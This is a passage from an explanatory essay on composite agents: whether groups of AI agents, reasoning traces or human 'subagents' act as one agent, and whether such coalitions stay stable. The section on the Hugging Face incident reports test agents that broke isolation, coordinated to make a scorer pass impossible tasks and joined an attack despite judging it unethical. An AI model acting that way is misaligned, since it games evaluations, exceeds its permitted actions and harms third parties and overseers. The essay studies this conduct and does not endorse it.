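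Conformity can even stop a group from acting as a sensible single agent would. Dolan describes a follow-up preprint in which the agents did lean towards one of the two positions. Groups of 50 often got stuck on the position their members leaned against, because an early majority had formed for it by chance. A few stubborn agents could also flip a whole group, which stayed flipped after the researchers removed those agents. Pettit's three employees also reached a result that none of them favoured, but their procedure kept the group's judgements consistent, whereas these AI groups stayed where chance or a few stubborn members had left them.

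### Ten agents guess a number

Agents that all do the same thing can't divide up work. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game that rewards agents for doing different things. Each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

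Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 53. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all then guess 6, it is 60. As long as they all change their guesses together, the total will swing between too low and too high. They can succeed if seven guess 5 and three guess 6, but nobody can tell them which three should guess 6.

Riedl looked for what information theorists call synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a simple example. The position of one switch tells us nothing about whether the light is on, but the positions of both settle it. For two agents, Riedl divides the information that their present guesses give about their next ones into four parts:

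I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

X₁ and X₂ are the two agents' present guesses, and T is the pair of next guesses. U₁ is what only X₁ reveals about T, U₂ is what only X₂ reveals, R is what either reveals by itself, and S is the synergy. For the staircase light, S is one bit and the other parts are zero.

A second test measures how well the group's total error predicts its next total error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it. If the current error provides 0.5 bits of information about the next one and each of the ten agents' guesses provides 0.02, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the whole has some predictive power that its members don't have separately. But if every guess provides the same 0.1 bits of information, the test subtracts them ten times and the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

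Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each also had a persona, with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, they had personas and were told to think about what the other agents might do.

Both tests found synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. In the second test, only about 3.5 per cent of groups showed significant synergy on their own at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. Riedl's case depends on combining results from many groups. This can reveal an effect too weak to detect in any one group, but it can also make a small flaw in the comparison with chance look like synergy. Riedl reduces this risk by repeating the analysis with several corrections.

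Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased this further. The guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction, and even then they predicted it hardly any better than the guesses of the best two. Riedl attributes the stability mainly to each agent adjusting to the same feedback. The three conditions also had similar success rates. Groups did better when their members had both shared and complementary information, and neither helped by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study as an example of how to check whether a group is more than the sum of its parts.

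This is better evidence of coordination than unanimity about a letter, but synergy doesn't require aims, as the staircase light shows. The groups also differed from a single agent. One agent in charge of all ten numbers could halve the range of possible totals each round and find any target from 1 to 1,000 within ten guesses. It would do equally well with three numbers or fifteen. In Riedl's preliminary experiments, each extra member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8 per cent. All the agents had the same goal, so the game doesn't show what would happen if their aims conflicted.

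### Voices inside one text

Some AI models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can read like an argument between several people. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this back-and-forth is part of why such models reason well. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each text asked and answered its own questions, shifted perspective, set views against each other or reconciled them. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and about 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

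The judge also divided each text among "perspectives". When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives, including one that proposed new wordings and one that objected when a proposal added to the original meaning. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and in debates between two speakers it attributed 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check doesn't show how often the judge would find several voices in the notes of one person who kept changing her mind.

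In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a smaller model that was associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Its text became more conversational, but it also checked its work and backtracked more often. A simpler reading is that "Oh!" prompts the model to look for mistakes, which wouldn't require a conversation inside the model. In their statistical analysis, checking and similar habits accounted for only part of the gain, but this doesn't establish that the rest came from such a conversation.

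In training experiments, models rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting began to question themselves and shift perspective without being told to. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues, particularly early in training. These results suggest that conversation is a useful way to reason, but they don't establish that the voices in it are agents.

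To count as a subagent, the voice that defended the sentence's original meaning would have to keep pursuing that aim as the text continued, not just sound different. Researchers could test this by deleting its objections and checking whether later text raised them again in new words. Even if it did, the model as a whole might have been trying to follow its instructions. One can also divide the same behaviour among voices in different ways, as with opposed personas in a pooled model. And if all the voices aim for a correct answer, their disagreements are conflicts of belief, like those between habit and planning.

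### A message board with 1,200 members

The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 were separate from the start. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them to take a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to OpenAI for six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse so much material, so many of the details are estimates.

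The agents had a common purpose. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. At first they shared ideas, then dozens or hundreds at a time joined larger projects to find a method that would work for everyone. About 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

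The agents also divided up the work. One became a major coordinator after concluding that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or indirectly. But METR estimates that it sent only about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, so it was not in sole command. The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they still sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

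Some agents risked their own chance of passing by taking part in experiments for what they called the "collective". Recruiters often looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and told one that it had no score left to lose and that its help could save hundreds of others. In Hamilton's terms, such an agent gave up almost nothing by helping, much less than a worker bee does. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help, so some of them apparently gave weight to the others' success.

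Few agents dissented. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Those that joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. A LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

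### One mind or many copies?

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares an AI swarm to a colony of bees. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he says bees have a hive mind, or "may even be better viewed as having one single mind", because everything they do serves the hive.

The comparison with a bee colony fits the agents' division of labour quite well. METR judges that the agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But worker bees have a common interest partly because most of them can pass on their genes only through relatives in the colony. The AI agents each had a separate task to pass, and they cooperated because one method could help them all. If a method had worked for only one of them, they might have become rivals.

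A simpler explanation is that many of the agents were copies of the same few models in the same predicament. If one copy cheats on an impossible task, others probably will too, just as identical thermostats in a cold building all switch on the heating. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggests that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and that communication helped. This is only a reader's guess, but it would explain why the agents were so interested in one another.

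Similarity can't explain everything. Ten copies that all did the same thing would fail at Riedl's guessing game, and 700 would mostly have repeated one another's work. Messages led the agents to do different jobs. But we can predict most of this by supposing that each agent wanted to pass its task, was inclined to help its peers, and could read the board. To show that the group had a further aim of its own, we would have to find something it did that we couldn't predict this way.

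Researchers could test whether the group has a purpose of its own by giving some agents a guaranteed pass and an unrelated task, then seeing whether they still worked for the board. If they left, the group's purpose would look like the sum of its members' purposes. If they stayed, researchers could try to distinguish loyalty to the group from a general tendency to help anyone who asks. The existing records can't settle this because nobody ran such tests. The duplicated work also counts against calling the group one agent, since an agent controlling all 700 could have avoided most of it.

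Agents' talk of a "collective" is weak evidence about whether they have become one agent. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes teams, causes and sacrifices, so they can use this language whether or not it describes how the group works. Such talk is even weaker evidence that the group was conscious. Riedl similarly notes that synergy arises in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought or consciousness.

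### Humans and a superintelligence as one being

A more speculative proposal includes humans in the composite agent. *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence*, a 2025 forum post, treats ordinary cognition as first-order and metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as second-order. It suggests that a superintelligence could add a third order, and that humans and the superintelligence would then form one "third-order cognition being".

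Among the proposal's criteria for such a being are that the identities of the human and the superintelligence are coupled, and that influence runs in both directions between the levels. The higher level must also do something that the lower levels can't account for, which the proposal calls "lower-order irreconcilability". *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* suggests measuring this by whether the higher level has a statistically significant advantage when all else is equal. The whole takes whatever action results after its parts have competed with and vetoed one another.

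The proposal counts thinking about thinking as second-order, however advanced it becomes. A person can take in a thought about her own thoughts, such as a therapist's advice to stop dwelling on something, without leaving the second order. Even very abstract mathematics would be only a further degree of metacognition. This responds to the objection that the third order is just more thinking about thinking, but it doesn't explain why a superintelligence would reach the third order. It might only be much better at second-order thinking.

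Another problem with the suggested measurement is that superior performance could help show that two levels of ability exist, but not that they belong to the same agent. A chess program has a large and statistically significant advantage over almost every human player, yet nobody thinks that the program and a player it beats are one agent. Two-way influence isn't enough either, because opponents in a chess game influence each other with every move.

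Critics of similar proposals to unite humans with AI say that such a union could be two things that only appear to be one. They compare it to a company merger in which the larger firm promises a partnership and then absorbs the smaller one. The proposal's defender calls this a good concern and replies that the union would need the right traits to be well aligned, but the proposal gives no evidence that it would have them. The proposal also suggests that a superintelligence may see us much as we see chimpanzees, which makes an equal partnership seem unlikely.

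Nobody has tested any of this, and no such being exists. If one did, it might pass the prediction test only as a country with a permanent dictator does, because the superintelligence would make every decision.

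## Would a mind made of conflicting agents be stable?

A composite agent is stable if it tends to keep its unity and its way of settling conflicts when its parts, their weights or its circumstances change. A union of humans and a superintelligence might begin as a partnership and end with the superintelligence making every decision. More ordinary composite agents can change in the same way. The woman at her desk could give work and sleep roughly equal weight for ten years, then start giving work so much weight that she hardly sleeps.

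### Four ways to lose the arrangement

The parts can split, after which no single set of aims predicts what they do. One part can take over. The parts can merge, so that a single aim replaces their separate ones. Or the weights can drift until the whole wants something quite different than it did at first.

| What happens | Does one agent remain? | What the whole loses |
|---|---|---|
| The parts split | No | Its unity |
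| One part takes over | Yes | The other parts' influence |
| The parts merge | Yes | The separate aims |
| The weights drift | Yes | Its original priorities |

Only a split ends the mind as an agent, though each piece may continue as a separate agent. After a takeover, the whole may be easier to predict than before, like a country with one permanent dictator. A merger leaves an agent that is no longer composite. Drift changes only the mind's priorities, and people survive a lot of it, since few adults want what they wanted at fifteen.

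A subagent could be worse off by its own standard if it loses all its influence in a takeover than if the mind splits, because after a split it could at least pursue its aim alone. Whether a conscious subject ends in any of these cases is a separate question, and the split-brain experiments did not settle it even for an actual split.

### Three subagents divide an evening

Suppose Work, Sleep and Hunger share a free evening, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. They start with a third each. Work and Sleep could take half each and leave Hunger with nothing. Hunger could then offer Work 60 per cent and keep 40, which is better for both of them. Sleep, now left out, could offer Hunger half, and Work could respond with an offer to Sleep.

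This bargaining might never end. Under any division, at least one subagent has a third of the evening or more, so the other two have at most two-thirds between them. Those two are a majority, so they could take the whole evening for themselves.

Cooperative game theory studies which groups agents form and how they share the gains. Its premise, according to *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, is that agents produce more value in collectives than individually. The theory has a standard test for whether a division is safe. A division is in the core if no group of members could get more by acting on its own:

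the sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every group S

Here xᵢ is the share of member i, and v(S) is the most that group S could get by itself. Any pair could get the whole evening, so a safe division would need x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least one and a half evenings. There is only one evening, so the core is empty.

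### What could hold the three together

The result changes if a pair loses something by breaking the agreement. Hunger can't leave the body, but it can make trouble. If the woman gets no dinner, she will write and sleep badly, so a pair that excludes Hunger might get only 1 − c, where c is the loss from the trouble. The core then contains at least one division if c is at least a third. When c is exactly a third, only the equal division is safe. When c is a half, any division that gives nobody more than half the evening is safe.

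If c is 1, a pair gains nothing by breaking away, so every division is stable, including one that gives Work the entire evening. A high c can therefore protect an unfair division as well as a fair one. Divisions would be similarly stable if every task needed skills from all three subagents, because no pair could do anything useful by itself.

Binding commitments help only if the right subagents make them first. If all three bind themselves to equal shares, that division is settled. But if Work and Sleep bind themselves to each other before Hunger can make an offer, the commitment makes their takeover permanent.

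When agents deal with each other repeatedly, trust can hold the whole group together, but it can also hold a faction together. Suppose Work, Sleep and Hunger divide each evening equally, until one evening Work and Sleep break the agreement and take half each. Each gains a sixth of an evening. If Hunger then teams up every evening with one of the two, chosen at random, and shares equally, Work and Sleep each get a quarter on average, a twelfth less than under the original agreement. Two such evenings cancel the gain, and a third leaves them worse off on average than if they had kept the agreement. However, if Work and Sleep trust each other enough to refuse Hunger's offers, they can go on taking half each indefinitely.

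All this assumes that subagents can make and compare offers. The system that makes a rat hungry presumably can't offer anything to the system that makes it sleepy, so the two can't conspire either. Bodies have other problems, such as cancer, and other remedies, such as policing. Parts that can bargain pose a further danger to the whole because they can conspire, but they can also make agreements that simpler parts can't.

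### How contracts could turn a committee into one agent

Wentworth first argued that a committee whose members can veto any change need not waste anything, even though no utility function describes its choices. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that this was wrong, because the members would do better by signing a contract that makes the committee act like a single agent. Wentworth credits Nate Soares with the original argument.

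Their example is another shared pizza, with these utilities.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by that route. They could agree in advance that John will give up his veto if David gives up his. Together they would then have a complete ranking of sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

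Whether David and John both gain from giving up their vetoes depends on which offers are likely. In an invented case, they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and receive at most one offer. If they have anchovy, someone will certainly offer them pepperoni. If they have mushroom, there is a one-in-five chance of an offer of anchovy. With both vetoes, they never swap, and their average utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with mushroom 40 per cent of the time, anchovy 10 per cent and pepperoni 50 per cent. John's average rises to 2.4, but David's falls to 1.7, so David would refuse to sign.

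Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. Suppose John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his with a probability of one in five. They then get mushroom 40 per cent of the time, anchovy 50 per cent and pepperoni 10 per cent. Anchovy is as common as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom a tenth of the time. David's average is now 2.1 and John's is 1.6, so both gain.

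The same trick works, they argue, whenever a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, as with pepperoni (B), mushroom (A) and anchovy (C) in the example. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. These preferences are unstable because the system has an incentive to replace them. If there are no such triples, we can sort the options into groups so that the system has no preference within a group and always prefers options from a higher group to those from a lower one. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function, so a system that has replaced its strongly incomplete preferences maximises utility.

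Wentworth's earlier pizza committee, with one pepperoni lover and one mushroom lover, isn't strongly incomplete, because we can treat pepperoni and mushroom as equally good for the committee as long as we allow an indifferent agent to refuse swaps. But the committee would become strongly incomplete if both members also liked extra cheese a little. It would then prefer pepperoni with extra cheese to ordinary pepperoni, but have no preference between mushroom and either of those. Almost any real mind has options this varied, so the argument should apply widely if it works.

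This kind of contract completes the preferences of the whole without changing those of the parts. David still prefers anchovy to pepperoni, and John still prefers mushroom to anchovy. The committee acts as though its parts had merged, but each part could still want to break the contract later.

### Who enforces the contract?

In the invented case, John will often want to break the contract and take back his veto once he has seen the random draw. Four times out of five, the draw leaves David's veto in place while John has given up his. They then get mushroom 40 per cent of the time and anchovy 60 per cent, which is worth 1.4 to John, less than the 1.5 he had without a contract. He gains on average only because he expects 2.4 the remaining one time in five.

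Wentworth and Lorell assume the subagents can make any contract they like, so this problem doesn't arise. They call their argument intuitive, not fully rigorous, and acknowledge several gaps. David and John must have the same beliefs about which offers will come, or they might not find a contract that both consider an improvement (though they could perhaps add bets or insurance). Bargaining over which contract to sign must not break down. The subagents also ignore the future when deciding on each swap, but think about it carefully when signing the contract.

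That last combination seems odd for two people sharing a pizza. Wentworth and Lorell point out that it makes more sense if something else sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system. No part would then have to keep a promise. But the pressure would come from what the designer wanted or selection favoured, which might not be good for the parts. A designer might also have reasons to leave the preferences incomplete.

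Markets give some idea of how well contracts unify agents with conflicting aims in practice. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists think no single utility function describes most real markets. If the argument applied to these markets, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest this may be a real business opportunity. It seems at least as likely that these contracts cost too much to write and enforce.

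Parties may even prefer to leave gaps in a contract. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, point out that people often leave out events they could foresee and describe. Including an event leaves less to argue about if it happens, but its terms become a point of comparison, which can make it harder to negotiate about anything else. For instance, if Work and Sleep agreed that the woman may stay up until three before a deadline, Work might start to treat three o'clock as reasonable on other nights.

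### Could planning replace the contract?

Elliott Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that people could reliably shut them down, so he had an interest in whether such preferences last. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he argues that the problem is the committee's short-sighted use of vetoes. He suggests what he calls the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows it never carries out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. Otherwise, it chooses arbitrarily.

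Under this rule, an agent that has mushroom and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni won't keep the mushroom, so a contract wouldn't improve the outcome. If the agent can't see the later offer, it will keep the mushroom and miss the pepperoni. But it won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth replied that agents seldom know which trades they will be offered later. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain trade as a gamble. If there is an even chance that anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, taking the anchovy is a gamble between the two. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between this gamble and mushroom, and then keeping the mushroom would not be a mistake.

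Another commenter thought it would be. Pepperoni is better than mushroom, and anchovy is neither better nor worse, so the gamble can't turn out worse and might turn out better. This sounds convincing, but Thornley points out that the principle behind it leads in a circle. Suppose someone can't rank a career in music against one in accountancy, and a dollar more or less in either makes no difference to this. By the same principle,

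- music beats a coin toss between music with a dollar less and accountancy with a dollar more;
- that coin toss beats accountancy;
- accountancy beats a coin toss between accountancy with a dollar less and music with a dollar more;
- that second coin toss beats music.

Thornley seems to be right about a single agent with several utility functions. Separate subagents are a harder case, because they still need to trust each other even if they plan ahead. John would give up mushroom for anchovy only because pepperoni might follow. Once they have the anchovy, David would rather keep it, and only his promise stops him from vetoing the trade to pepperoni. The commenter came to think that the Caprice Rule amounts to choosing a whole plan at the start and carrying it out. If so, a committee that follows the rule needs much the same commitment as one that signs a contract.

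*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply from August 2023, proves that an agent with a similar rule can avoid both certain losses and missed gains, even under uncertainty. It also examines whether following the rule would gradually complete the agent's preferences anyway. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay in one direction with a bucket of water in another. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay from the start.

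The agent may also meet options it had never considered, and its earlier choices can then settle some comparisons it would otherwise have left open. The reply proves that this process has a limit. Suppose the agent can rank all the careers in music and all those in accountancy, but can never rank a career in music against one in accountancy. However many choices it faces, its choice between at least one music career and one accountancy career will stay open. The proof assumes, among other things, that no chance events intervene.

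Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences has just completed them all at once. This is a good point if we only want to predict behaviour, since we could treat the mule as an agent that wants hay while the plan lasted. But the division might reappear when something happened that the plan didn't cover, so a mind like this could act with a single aim for years without its agents having merged.

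Thornley also concedes that an agent has a reason to keep its preferences but no such reason to keep a lack of preference. If it prefers x to y, changing that preference would lead to choices that are worse by its present standard. But if it has no preference between them and came to prefer x, it would choose x, which it doesn't now consider any worse than y. So even if nothing forces a divided mind to complete its preferences, it may not resist a change that completes them.

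### Why a mind might stay a coalition

Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency*, which precedes his proposal for markets, auctions and votes, starts from an argument that AI systems would systematise their goals as they became more intelligent, replacing many particular aims with fewer and simpler ones until only one was left. Ngo thinks that some minds would resist this, and suggests that their existing goals might protect themselves.

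His account rests on three assumptions. The first is that we can treat an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation. The second is that the agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and that this goal has to bargain with the others. The third is that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

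If these assumptions hold, the mind's eventual aims depend heavily on where it started. A fairly stupid subagent could keep its influence after others had become much more intelligent, because it secured that influence early. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does. A mind with a single simple aim is then an extreme case, in which the goal of systematising is so strong that it always prevails. His example of a coalition that has lasted is the United States, which began as a union of states and has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since. It also shows how much harm keeping such a union together can involve, since several states tried to leave and it took a civil war to bring them back.

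Ngo admits that it isn't clear what would make agreements between subagents binding. A later version of an agent may be under great pressure to break promises that an earlier, badly mistaken version made, and the earlier version may have been too stupid to predict whether anyone would keep them. He suggests that the later version could reason by symmetry that if it breaks its predecessor's commitments, it has little reason to expect its successor to keep the ones it makes. Ainslie's account of willpower is similar in that it also depends on later selves taking notice of what earlier ones did. According to MATS, Ngo's students have taken on a project that treats past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict.

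Ngo adds that old promises become easier to keep as an agent gets richer and more capable. This is plausible for a promise to spend a little time on an old hobby. It is less reassuring if the old and new goals are directly opposed, because a more capable agent would also have more to gain from breaking the promise.

Coalitions also tend to become inefficient. Ngo borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organisational rot, in which the boundaries between departments break down as an organisation ages and it works less and less well. A coalition is prone to this if every subagent has a say in every decision. Giving subagents clear areas of responsibility might help, as might reorganising them from time to time, though they would have little reason to trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

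### Are the parts big enough to negotiate?

The assumption that subagents understand their situation is the most doubtful of the three. Ngo acknowledges that people still debate how far AI systems themselves have this understanding, so attributing it to their parts is more speculative. He finds it plausible for large subagents, such as those corresponding to a broad worldview, and less plausible for smaller ones. His main argument is that inner conflict in humans is hard to describe without it. But the best human evidence comes from conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves, as when someone puts her alarm clock across the room to make herself get up. Each of those selves can plan with her whole brain, while two parts of her brain acting at the same moment would have to share it.

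A critic of Ngo's view adds that the parts must be large relative to the whole, with distinct aims and enough influence to negotiate over what it does. Otherwise, calling the whole a coalition doesn't help predict its behavior. A person consists of trillions of cells, but nobody predicts her choices by modeling negotiations between them. Even large parts may not be enough. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of organisms with separate jobs, yet a swimmer can treat it as one jellyfish. When parts cooperate this well, describing the whole as a single agent works, and describing it as a coalition adds little.

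This demand is reasonable, and a coalition could meet it. For example, it might give something up to settle a conflict by a fair coin toss, a preference that no weighted sum can express. Ngo cites arguments that the result of bargaining need not obey the usual axioms of utility theory. If a mind sometimes gave something up for fairness between its parts, we would have some reason to call it a coalition, though a single agent that cared about fair procedures might do the same.

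The critic also doubts that a coalition would last, because its members could avoid bargaining by choosing a leader at random. Ngo replies that this would be very wasteful. Alice and Bob, for example, would do better to share their cake than to let a random leader take all of it. He accepts that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes do, but thinks countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. This is rather weak evidence about minds, because democracies have been common for only a small part of history. The argument also relies on competition between countries, and a mind with no rivals would not face such competition.

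### Losing influence a little at a time

A subagent can also lose influence without a takeover or a contract. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) discusses how an AI system should help a person whose parts want different things. Several seemingly fair methods favour some parts over others for reasons that have little to do with what matters to the person.

Under Critch's rule, the parts that predict events best get more weight. Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel" because a part with limited capacity has to divide it between modelling the world and working out what it values. A part with complicated values has less capacity left for prediction, so it loses influence to parts with simpler values. They see a similar danger in markets. If computation is the currency, values that take less computation will tend to gain a larger share, or the parts will have to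 simplify what they care about. For example, a wish for more money presumably takes less computation than a wish to be a good friend.

Such changes can be too small to notice and still add up. If a part loses 2 per cent of its weight each week, it has about 35 per cent of its original weight after a year and 12 per cent after two. Proofs that an arrangement survives any sufficiently small change don't help, because together these changes make a large one. A subagent that understood its situation would notice and object, perhaps by demanding a minimum weight, but one that only pursued its aim from moment to moment would continue with less and less effect.

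### What happens when a divided mind reflects

A divided mind may not be able to avoid these problems by thinking carefully about what it really wants. Kulveit and Hadshar show why with a simple model, in which a system has parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the system wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the individual parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

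What a person asks for can conflict badly with what the person's parts want. If a woman asks an AI assistant to make her more productive, an assistant that acts only on the request might make her stop caring about her friends, her family and art, since they compete with her work. If a man asks for help choosing a holiday with his partner, an assistant that looks past the request to his parts, and simulates years of argument among them, might conclude that he secretly wants to break up, and book somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Both assistants give the person something they want in one sense, but destroy a balance they had been living with.

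Giving every part more time to think has a similar problem, because some parts might change a lot and others hardly at all. Kulveit and Hadshar also point out that a better way of bargaining might not preserve the old balance, and that it isn't clear whether it should.

People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to care less about money. Including these doesn't guarantee agreement, because a person may have many possible stable sets of values, perhaps infinitely many. Each is a fixed point, meaning that someone who held those values would endorse them on reflection. For example, a woman who came to value ambition might approve of being ambitious, but she could instead have come to value leisure and approved of that.

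When a mind's agents conflict, its choice can depend on the order in which it compares the options. Suppose a person's agents Work, Sleep and Hunger rank finishing an application, cooking and going to bed. A majority prefers finishing to cooking, cooking to bed, and bed to finishing. If she compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, she always chooses the one she left until last. For example, if she starts with finishing and cooking, finishing wins but then loses to bed. If she starts with cooking and bed, cooking wins but then loses to finishing.

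The order of conflicts can also matter without a cycle of this kind, if settling one conflict changes the weights for the next. Suppose Work has a weight of 0.40, Sleep 0.35 and Friendship 0.25, and whenever two of them conflict, the stronger absorbs the weaker one's weight. If Work and Sleep conflict first, Work rises to 0.75 and then defeats Friendship. If Sleep and Friendship conflict first, Sleep rises to 0.60 and then defeats Work. Either way, the woman ends up with a single aim and no agent left to oppose it.

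If she scored each option by a weighted sum with fixed weights, the order would make no difference, because an option's score wouldn't depend on what she compared it with. The trouble arises when each decision changes the rule for the next one, as tends to happen when people reflect on their priorities.

A commenter on *The self-unalignment problem* is untroubled by the existence of several fixed points and argues that many of them are good. In the commenter's view, any process said to lead to a unique answer must be favouring that answer somewhere, and we need a way of reasoning that we trust by our own standards. Kulveit replies that he worries less about the number of fixed points than about starting a process one doesn't understand. He would expect reasonable results from humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but wouldn't trust a series of language models to deliberate for as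 long about how to train their successors.

The commenter is right that having several possible results isn't a fault in itself. But the order in which conflicts are settled can decide which subagent wins. In the example with three weights, Sleep can end up with everything if its conflict with Friendship is settled first, even though Work starts with more weight. Subagents that understood this would fight over the order before discussing any of the conflicts, and Friendship, which loses in either order, would do best to keep the discussion from starting.
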